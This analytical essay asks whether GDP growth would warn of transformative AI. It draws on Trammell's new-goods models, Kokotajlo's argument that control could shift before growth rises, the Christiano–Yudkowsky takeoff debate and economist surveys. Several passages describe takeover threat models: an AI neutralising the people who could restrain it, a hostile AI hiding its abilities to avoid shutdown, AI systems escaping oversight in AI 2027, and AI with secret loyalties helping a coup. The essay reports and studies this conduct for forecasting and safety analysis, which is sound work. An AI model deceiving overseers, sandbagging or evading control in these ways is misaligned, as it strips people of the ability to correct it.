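| 0.1 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

Spending multiplied by growth comes to 400% in every row, so GDP grows at a constant 400% a year. Output of each good eventually grows extremely fast, but by then people spend almost nothing on it.

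The 400% figure assumes that a good becomes free one year after its first sale. If that took 100 years, growth would be 4%. Trammell tentatively suggests that a process like this explains why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since birth rates fell. He cites economist James Bessen's finding that as several important kinds of goods became more plentiful, their share of spending rose and later fell. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) independently derives steady measured growth from a constant flow of new goods, without exponential growth in quantity, quality or variety.

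In this model, a general speed-up would still show in GDP. If AI cut the time from first sale to abundance from 100 years to ten, GDP growth would rise from 4% to 40%. Growth would stay low only if AI also changed which goods people buy.

### Why GDP has been a useful guide so far

Richer countries are obviously better places to live, even if real GDP is only loosely connected to well-being. Trammell explains how this is possible with an example in which GDP looks reliable but is the worst possible guide to the future. The quantity of food grows by 5% a year, string quartets at half that rate, haircuts at a third of it, and so on down a long list. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. Each invention makes them better off, but the slowest-growing good eventually dominates spending, so long-run GDP growth is 5% with one good, 2.5% with two and 1% with five. The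 more prosperous futures therefore always have lower GDP.

Yet in any given year, countries with higher GDP can afford more of whatever goods exist. If bad weather cuts all production by 10%, GDP and well-being fall together. Over centuries both rise, since people have more of the old goods as well as some new ones. The familiar correlations between GDP and well-being would therefore all appear in this economy. But they are not evidence about how the two would compare across futures with different inventions, because we observe only one history.

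The output of new goods may not generally grow slowly. Semiconductors, for example, are a recent invention, and their output has grown far faster than the number of concerts. But Trammell gives two reasons why a greater variety of goods might slow measured growth. The same number of researchers must spread their efforts over more products, and if companies learn mainly by producing, they improve slowly at making goods they still produce in small numbers. He does not estimate how likely different technological futures are, so his view that GDP and prosperity are only weakly correlated across them is a judgement supported by examples.

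### Whether tastes or automation cause the slowdown

The February 2025 version included automation explicitly. People start with one good, whose quantity grows by 2% a year. A technological advance then automates all production and makes possible a second good that people never tire of. Productivity rises by 30% a year for 14 years, and people use all the extra capacity to make the new good, until the old one accounts for 1/67 of their spending. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in making the new one stops improving. GDP then grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, compared with 2% before automation.

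A reader objected online that the example's assumptions about tastes caused the slowdown in growth. He rebuilt the example so that both goods were available from the start and nothing was automated, and growth still slowed once people had enough of the first good. He argued that this was another case of Baumol's cost disease, and that if AI sped up all production equally, growth would rise in proportion unless people happened to be switching to slow-growing goods at the same time.

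Trammell agreed that the mechanism was basically Baumol's. But economists who cite Baumol usually have in mind work that only people can do, and Trammell's example includes no such work. He also said the timing need not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production may also make the new goods possible. Still, he said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the acceleration from automation, and that the new goods might just as easily grow faster than average.

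The objection is right about the mechanism, but new goods would need a very large share of spending to keep GDP growth low. Suppose AI made output of everything that exists today grow by 30% a year, while output of new goods grew by 1%. GDP growth would fall to 3% only once new goods made up 93% of all spending. If their share rose by 5 percentage points a year, that would take almost 19 years, and GDP growth would stay above 15% for the first ten. Trammell's example has 14 years of 30% growth before the slowdown. New goods could therefore end a period of explosive GDP growth without anyone becoming poorer, but their share of spending would have to rise extraordinarily fast to keep GDP growth low from the start.

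### Base-year prices and free orange juice

Valuing every year's output at the prices of one fixed year would avoid these results. GDP would then depend only on current quantities, so an economy that returned to its original quantities would also return to its original GDP. The slowdown in the food example would also disappear. With prices fixed at their levels in the year of the even split, growth 57 years later would be about 4.6%, compared with 1.4% under chain-weighting.

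The AI researcher John Wentworth defends valuing output at old prices for some purposes. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), he notes that official US real GDP has risen only about sixfold since 1960, although the electronics on his desk would have cost hundreds of times an average person's annual income then, if anyone could have made them at all. He argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, so its smooth past growth is no evidence that AI's effects will arrive smoothly.

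A good that gets cheaper loses weight in chain-weighted GDP only if its share of spending falls. In an example that Charles Jones wrote for the San Francisco Fed (2002), people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Output of computers grows by 10% a year, while output of oranges stays constant. Chain-weighted growth stays at 5% a year because computers always keep half the weight. With base-year prices, growth climbs towards 10% because computers make up a rising share of output valued at those prices.

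US statisticians used base-year prices until the 1990s and ran into the same problem. According to the San Francisco Fed, the American economy grew by 6.6% in 1998 at 1992 prices, but by just under 4% with chain-weighting. The result also depends on which year's prices are used, as in the earlier example of computing and care.

Trammell replies with an example adapted from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a substance called ice-nine freezes the oceans. If it had turned them into orange juice instead, the juice would be worth, at $2 a litre, more than 20 million times what the world now produces in a year. Trammell writes that this would be a weird world with free orange juice for people near the beach, and that nobody should say its economy had exploded.

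This is a good objection to using base-year GDP as a measure of prosperity, but Wentworth says that it doesn't measure prosperity. He recommends old prices as a guide to how crazy the future would look to someone today, and by that standard oceans of orange juice should count for a lot. Trammell's less dramatic example is a stronger objection to Wentworth's view. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, GDP at today's prices might grow enormously while the streets looked much as they do now. Measuring GDP at base-year prices also requires a price for things that nobody could make in the base year, such as a smartphone in 1960, and a technology that brings many new goods would make that problem worse.

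### Trammell's estimates

Trammell still takes the possibility of very fast GDP growth seriously. In a robot economy, growth depends on how quickly machines can copy themselves. An octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring a year, and he sees no reason why machines could not eventually do better. If machines matched that rate, and the world kept its present saving rate of about 27%, growth would be more than two million times as fast as today's.

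He treats a figure of about that size as the central case if people automate everything, but his middle 50% range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. After 25 years at 30%, GDP would be about 700 times as large, and he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and new ones.

He also sees about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. The good might be a natural resource that production needs, or something people want for its own sake, such as an unspoilt beach, a historical artefact, a clear flight path for a private jet or another person's attention. A government could remove some of these limits by banning trade in the scarce good, which would make measured growth explode but leave people worse off.

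The two estimates combine as follows. There is a one in three chance of a fixed-supply bottleneck. In the remaining two thirds of cases, there is a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate:

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Trammell expects that machines will probably end up doing everything, yet he gives only about even odds that world GDP will ever grow faster than about 30% a year. Two thirds of the chance that it never will comes from goods in fixed supply. New goods that grow slowly even though machines can make them are one of several possibilities behind the other third, along with regulation and slow adoption, so the quartet example contributes less to the estimate than you might expect from its prominence.

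## Scenarios in which control shifts before growth rises

Even if AI eventually makes GDP grow very fast, the growth may come too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020 because people were using growth figures to judge how close advanced AI was. Some told him that AI could not transform the world within five years, since it would already be adding to growth if it were that close. Others reasoned that anyone who thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should put the chance of 8% world growth by 2025 at nearly 50%. Kokotajlo rejected both inferences. His argument is about the order of events, so it could be right even if growth later reached 30% or 300%.

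### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. If world growth speeds up in the next few decades, advances in AI will almost certainly be the cause. Kokotajlo considered fusion power, space mining and 3D printing as alternatives and thought none of them likely to do it within twenty years.
2. Advances in AI would also cause an AI-related point of no return.
3. The two effects may require different abilities.
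4. They may also follow those abilities after different delays.

He concludes that the point of no return could come years before growth rises, or years after. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. He compares forecasting AI from GDP trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

In symbols, let $t_C$ be the date when AI first has the abilities needed to take control, and $d_C$ the time it then needs. Let $t_G$ and $d_G$ be the same for faster growth. Control shifts first if

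$$t_C + d_C < t_G + d_G$$

Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2028 but takes eight years to spread through the economy, while AI that could take control arrives in 2032 and takes two years to do so. Control then shifts in 2034 and growth rises in 2036. So control can shift first even if taking control requires more advanced AI than speeding up growth does.

The premises show that the order is uncertain, but not which order is more likely. That uncertainty is enough to undermine the inferences Kokotajlo was attacking. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come first, though he calls his arguments inconclusive.

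He also sketches a dilemma for anyone who relies on growth as a warning. If the important abilities arrive together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth rises only after the outcome has been settled. If they arrive separately, the ones that raise growth could come before or after the ones that matter for control. This second case is a weaker reason to ignore growth, because growth would still give some warning whenever it rose first. Growth is therefore still worth watching, although the absence of a rise would not be evidence of safety.

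### Routes to a point of no return

Kokotajlo lists eight ways in which people could lose control while growth was still ordinary, and says there may be others. The most dramatic is a political or military takeover by AI systems. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to run an economy, since AI researchers have often been wrong about which abilities would come first. A takeover might also be quicker than accelerating world growth, which would require companies to design and test new products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms. Some wars and many political struggles are over within two years.

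The comparison is more convincing for politics than for war, because a political adviser needs no factories, while armies need manufactured weapons and are slow to adopt new technology. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress that Kokotajlo helped to write, bureaucracy slows the American military's use of AI.

An AI system with the wrong goals might at first only need to neutralise the people who could restrain it, and then wait. When Kokotajlo wrote, he thought these people were a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If the safety method used on the system were defective, the system would only have to support the powerful people who already believed the method worked. Rivalry between AI systems would not necessarily protect people either, since European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another.

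The opposition is much larger now, so an AI system would have many more people to win over than Kokotajlo assumed. By late 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, although people who praise such limits may not accept them in practice.

People could also cause a point of no return by using AI that has no goals of its own. Kokotajlo's example is a company or government project that dismisses the risks and uses its latest AI to win the argument about them. He thought more sinister uses were possible but less likely.

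Control could also shift through damage to public reasoning. If persuasive AI made it much harder for people to agree on what was true, they might also fail to agree on safety measures or regulation, even if nobody intended this. The damage would not show in GDP, which might even rise a little, since advertising and entertainment count as output. Of these scenarios, this one would also be the hardest to assign a date, because no single event would mark the loss of control.

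AI might make it easier to cause a global catastrophe than to speed up global growth. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy. Dozens may be too many, since only nine states have nuclear weapons, but the comparison would hold with a smaller number. Charles Jones's point about weak links supports the comparison, because an attacker has to break only one link, while growth requires nearly all of them to improve.

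Kokotajlo argues that having many routes makes it more likely that at least one of them comes before growth rises. The size of this effect depends on whether the routes are independent. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 47% chance that at least one happened. But several of these routes share assumptions, such as that AI will become very good at persuasion and that firms will be slow to adopt it. If they all depended on the same assumptions, the combined chance might be hardly more than 10%.

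### An AI that costs $10,000 an hour

The most useful of Kokotajlo's scenarios for thinking about GDP involves a very expensive AI. A government works with a leading technology company and requisitions all the large computing centres in the country. Together they build an AI with roughly human-level abilities that costs $10,000 per hour of human-speed thinking. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting what people will do.

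Running 100 copies for a working year of 2,000 hours would cost

$$100 \times 2{,}000 \times \$10{,}000 = \$2 \text{ billion}$$

A government or a large company could easily afford that, and it is about 0.002% of world output. Replacing 10 million workers for the same number of hours would cost

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \$10{,}000 = \$200 \text{ trillion}$$

Replacing fewer than 0.3% of the world's workers with this AI would cost nearly twice world GDP. If 100 very capable advisers were enough to win a political struggle, the AI could win one while still far too expensive to change the economy.

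How long this would last depends on how fast the price fell. For the AI to replace 10 million workers at a cost of 1% of world GDP, its price would have to fall by a factor of about 180, to about $55 an hour. If the price halved every two and a half years, as the price of computation has, this would take about 19 years. If better software cut the price tenfold every year, it would take a little over two years.

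An expensive AI could also raise growth through its ideas. A hundred copies cannot do the work of millions, but one of them might design a better battery that factories everywhere could make. However, the world already has about 10 million researchers, so 100 more would have to be extraordinarily good to change the growth rate. Winning a political struggle would also take extraordinary ability, and there is no obvious way to compare the two requirements.

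The point doesn't depend on a price as high as $10,000, because computing power may be scarce even when each copy is cheap. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 by March 2027. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, which is equivalent to 1.5 million coders, or perhaps 6 million if the copies work nights and weekends. Even 6 million would be less than 0.2% of the world's 3.6 billion workers, though an enormous workforce for one laboratory. OpenBrain assigns the copies to AI research, where they have far more effect than they would in the wider economy.

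### Models kept off the market

Growth could also stay ordinary if the owners of the best technology don't sell it. Kokotajlo imagined a cold war in which rival superpowers kept most of the best AI research to themselves. AI that could raise growth would exist, but hardly anyone could use it.

AI companies are now withholding some of their strongest models, mostly for other reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely, and the models have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies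 to stop training new models.

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Publishing the proof added essentially nothing to GDP. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." These cases support part of Kokotajlo's argument because they show that a model can affect the outside world before anyone can buy it.

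But this is weak evidence that control is shifting. People at the companies are noticing the danger and arguing about it, and after a point of no return their arguments could no longer change the outcome. Whether to reserve future models for internal use is still under debate, and most of the account comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI says only that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic says only that it may slow down or hold back, even at a cost. No one knows how much these models would add to growth if the companies sold them, since slow adoption and bottlenecks would limit their effect too.

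Companies also withhold models for ordinary reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which appeared stronger than the best model it was selling. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026), the company used Model 2 heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Some of the model's value may therefore reach customers through later products.

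Developers can also withhold a model partially or temporarily. OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities, then announced a broad release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first. A delay of a few months would hardly affect annual growth figures.

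If growth gives no warning, the natural alternative is to test the models directly, but this is becoming harder. Anthropic was less confident about the risks of Model 2 than about those of earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability.

### Christiano's case that growth comes first

Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before anyone builds AI powerful enough to take over. He predicts a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. He also expects it to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. He thinks large effects would come sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal before powerful AI arrived.

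He argues mainly that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. People would use the slightly worse AI because it would still be extremely valuable, and growth would rise. It would also be nearly as useful to armies as the more powerful one. A company or country with the best AI would therefore face rivals whose AI was almost as good, which would make a sudden takeover harder.

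Some historical evidence supports this view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing the debate, lists ships, computers and chess programs among the technologies that improved gradually. AI developers also have strong reasons to fix obvious weaknesses in their products. If a simple change would make a model ten times as useful, a company will probably have made it already, so fewer sudden jumps remain.

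Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that progress will speed up as it gets better. He has guessed that once AI contributes about as much as people do in some field, its contribution would take around a year to double, rather than a few weeks.

Slow adoption could delay growth until after control shifts. Electricity took about fifty years to change the economy, and weaker AI would have only until stronger AI replaced it. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each version and raise growth before a much better one arrived. This is plausible for software that people can start using the day it comes out, but less so for anything that needs new machinery or official approval.

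If Christiano is right, governments will have time to see what is happening, and developers will be able to try out safety methods on AI that is not yet dangerous. But his test guarantees less warning than it seems to. Suppose world output grew by 3%, 3%, 35% and 45% in four successive years. Output would have multiplied by 2.08, so a one-year doubling straight afterwards would still count as a slow takeoff. Only two of the four years would have looked unusual, and the GDP figures for each year would have come out after that year ended.

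According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely but gives a fast one about a one in three chance.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects roughly ordinary growth until an AI kills everyone, so he thinks people may never measure a year of extremely fast growth. He debated the question with Christiano in late 2021.

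One of his reasons is that he expects governments to obstruct AI, as they already forbid or delay many other things that would make the world richer, including migration and house building. He has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. This could happen because a hostile AI would not wait for the kind of permission that companies need to put such cars on the road.

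He also thinks a capable AI with hostile goals might hide its abilities if it expected people to shut it down. Its owners would then get less economic value from it than it could provide, so growth would stay lower than the technology allowed. This scenario requires an AI that is good at deceiving people but not yet able to defeat them. No one could tell from growth data whether such an AI was hiding its abilities or lacked them.

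Yudkowsky's deeper disagreement with Christiano is about whether steady technical progress has steady effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is the same in both years, and someone who knew what to measure could have drawn a smooth curve, but nobody would have seen that curve in the economy.

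Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Human brains are broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but several times larger, and only humans build nuclear reactors. He thinks evolution came across a general kind of intelligence that worked for reactors as well as for stone tools, and that AI developers could come across something similar. The blog's summary turns this into a timescale for AI, though it calls the comparison very forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the 7 million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern humans correspond to about one year. Chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so there would be no four-year doubling first.

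Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave large improvements in those abilities unused. AI companies would not leave such improvements unused, because they are trying to make useful products. This is a good answer to the analogy, and it persuaded the blog's author not to put too much weight on chimpanzees. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's more general point, that an AI might be only a little better than its predecessor but still be the first that can do something decisive. Similarly, a nuclear reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001.

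Events since 2021 have given both of them some support. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, while Christiano initially gave under 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But Christiano had also predicted that coding assistants would start out almost useless and improve step by step until they greatly sped up programming, which is roughly what has happened.

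Neither prediction was about growth. Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before any large economic effect, so the medal counts against his expectations about progress in mathematics more than those about GDP. The ordinary growth of the past few years doesn't help decide between the two men either, because both expected it. Their growth forecasts would differ only for the last few years before AI became powerful enough to take over.

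### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo answers three objections in his essay. The simplest is that every measure is imperfect, and world GDP at least is concrete. He replies that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and that people can find better measures. He proposes judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the first point of no return:

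- whether smaller failures come first, so that people can learn from them;
- whether the important AI systems differ from one another or are all versions of one model;
- how many people are worried about the risk;
- whether many projects are close to the lead or only a few;
- how strange and fast-changing the world has become.

The more of these conditions a takeoff meets, the slower it is by his definition. This definition is closer to what matters for safety, but two people could look at the same events and disagree about how slow the takeoff was. A takeoff can also meet some of the conditions and not others. For example, the withheld models have already caused incidents to learn from, and many people are worried, but very few companies have the most powerful systems.

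Under this definition, takeoff can be faster or slower than the acceleration in growth. In the $10,000 scenario, the takeoff is fast, but output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, because the AI is so expensive and its owners restrict its use. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable but weaker AI spreads for years and alarms everyone. A more capable AI then neutralises its opposition before the weaker technology has raised growth. By the time the weaker technology does raise growth, even better technology takes it from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's.

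Someone might also object that profitable uses of AI will surely come before a point of no return, so their absence is evidence that that point is far away. On this view, the value of AI companies might be a better measure than GDP, and Kokotajlo agrees that it would be significantly better. Investors can raise a company's value years before its products affect national output, although they can also be wrong.

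The remaining objection is that, while there may be several ways to take control, there are far more ways to be economically useful, so some rise in growth ought to come first. He replies that AI has to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, to speed up growth. By the time it can do that many, it may well be able to do the few that matter for a point of no return.

Whether this reply works depends on which growth model is right. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, so automating even a tenth or a fifth of them would probably be visible in GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's model, making all cognitive work free would raise output by less than a fifth in total. If bottlenecks are that strong, AI could do most of the work of a political adviser, a military planner and a programmer while growth looked normal. Economists who expect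 modest growth therefore lend some support to Kokotajlo's argument.

His 30% refers to tasks that AI has taken over, and AI may be able to do tasks long before it takes them over. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated how quickly AI would become able to do more of the economy's tasks. If AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrives this century, he gives an even chance that it comes less than three years after AI could readily automate 20% of them, and a one in four chance that it comes within a year. He expects AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, which would speed up the later stages. If progress were that fast and firms needed five years to adopt new AI, most of the effect on growth would come after AI could already do all cognitive tasks.

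A short online post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, adds that the obstacles affect some uses of AI more than others. Laws that stop AI from transforming housing or medicine would probably not stop researchers from using it to work on AI safety. Very capable AI could therefore help reduce the risk while GDP changed little. The post also asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment by occupation would have shown it long before anyone could detect the change in total output.

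### Three later scenarios

Three works published in 2025 describe in more detail how people might lose control. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how a small group could seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slower loss of influence. The three works differ in what growth would look like when control shifted.

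| Scenario | How control shifts | Growth at the time |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI systems automate AI research and escape effective oversight | Most of the economy is not yet automated |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people use AI to seize power | Could be ordinary or high |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop depending on people | Could be high for years |

In *AI 2027*, AI has begun to take some jobs by late 2026, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. In January 2027 the company OpenBrain finishes an early version of Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's progress on algorithms. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, partly because it is dangerous and partly to use it for the company's own research. China steals it in February. By March the stronger Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer, and by May the American president has seen it in a briefing, but the public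 still cannot use either model.

In the scenario summarized in *Introducing AI 2027*, AI systems reach superintelligence around the end of 2027 and automate most of the economy about a year later, by around 2029. The critical events happen before that automation, some of them even before superintelligence. In September 2027, OpenBrain has a model whose goals differ from the company's and which is helping to design its own successor. GDP statistics for that quarter would not appear until late October at the earliest, and they would mostly describe an economy that had no access to the model.

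The story assumes that automated research accelerates as fast as its authors think plausible, and its conclusions about the order of events depend on that speed. If the same steps took fifteen years instead of two, companies would have time to sell each generation of AI, and growth would probably rise in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI were already holding back stronger models in 2026, earlier than in the story. That doesn't make the rest of the schedule more likely, because a company can withhold a model without being anywhere near superintelligence.

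An AI-enabled coup does not require AI with its own goals. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI projects are most likely to lead one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Its analysis focuses on AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. AI systems could do this work instead, and they might be loyal only to the leader or have secret loyalties that others failed to detect.

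The other risk factor for a coup is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If only a few people can use the best models, those models add little to GDP but give their users a large advantage over everyone else. Wide access would raise growth and reduce that advantage. Ordinary growth together with very capable hidden AI would therefore be a worse sign than either on its own. But wide access also makes it easier for criminals and terrorists to misuse AI, so a company can have a good reason to restrict access, even though this makes a coup easier.

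A coup is a shift of control, though it may not be a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. The new rulers might keep their AI systems under human control and even reduce the risk from AI, while everyone else loses any say in how they are governed. Economic growth could rise or fall afterwards.

Gradual disempowerment reverses the order Kokotajlo describes. Kulveit and co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures depend on people, and serve them partly for that reason. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible, since a firm that insists on human managers could lose business to one that doesn't. The effects also reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer employ many people use their wealth to influence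 laws and public opinion.

Growth could stay very high while labour's share of income fell towards zero, as it does in Restrepo's model. A forecaster watching GDP would see the acceleration in good time but might take it as a good sign. Labour's share of income, or the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages, would be more informative.

People who don't work are not always powerless, however. Pensioners in rich democracies vote, own property and often have a lot of political influence. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments depend less on the work of their citizens. Many of these states are authoritarian, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one and saves much of its oil money in a public fund. If Norway fared better because it was already a stable democracy, people's chances of keeping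 their influence depend on how strong their institutions are before AI takes over most of the work.

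## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

Growth models and scenarios can produce almost any growth rate, depending on their assumptions, so it helps to know which outcomes informed people consider likely. Surveys provide direct evidence of this, and interest rates provide indirect evidence. Investors who expected explosive growth or human extinction would have less reason to save, which would push rates up.

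### The survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

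- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
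- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios described what AI could do but not how widely people used it, so respondents had to judge adoption themselves.

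On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% on average, and the public gave it 18%.

The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in US real GDP. The brackets give the range in which the typical respondent thought growth had an 80% chance of falling.

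| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is slightly higher than most government and private forecasts for the same years, which are close to 2%. If growth rose to 3.5%, the American economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than at 2.5%. That would be a large gain, but the United States grew faster than 3.5% a year for two decades after the Second World War.

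Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs. A few of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

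### Disagreement about effects

For the years to 2029, the median economist in the survey expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives the overall forecast of about 2.5%. An economist who accepted the same growth rates but gave the rapid scenario a 50% chance would forecast only about 2.8%. These results are evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

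Karger and colleagues confirmed this by breaking down the variance in economists' forecasts for those years. Over 80% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. A separate panel questioned in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents did, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

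The scenarios are broad, however. "Rapid" covers both AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks and AI that is vastly better, so two economists who both gave it 14% could have imagined very different systems. The calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios. The true share due to disagreement about AI progress is therefore probably higher than 0.3%, but it would have to be many times higher to overturn the result.

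### What the survey cannot show

The survey covers growth, work, inequality and life satisfaction, but not whether people would lose control of important decisions. Its closest measure is labour's share of output, which is about 55% now. In the rapid scenario, economists expect this share to fall to 45% by 2050, and AI experts expect 40%. Economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about changes in this direction, but respondents did not say whether workers would lose political influence as a result.

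Another problem is that respondents had to assume a scenario that most of them considered unlikely. Someone who doubts that robots will be able to work in any factory by 2030 may imagine a milder version. Some respondents did change the scenario in their written explanations, most often by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. If physical work still needs people, it remains a bottleneck, so the 3.5% may partly reflect a less automated world than the one in the question. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed on screen.

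Only about 3% of the experts contacted for the survey completed it, and two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known. The paper adjusts the economists' answers for experience and region, but it cannot adjust for the traits that make someone willing to spend eight hours on the questions.

### Forecasts of explosive growth

Some published forecasts are far higher. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, though Karger and colleagues report these odds as assuming that labour-replacing AI arrives, which would make the overall chance lower. Trammell, who co-wrote the survey paper, gives similar odds that world growth will ever exceed about 30%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial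 intelligence* (2026). The same paper quotes Yudkowsky's figure of 5% a year for growth before the sudden end he expects.

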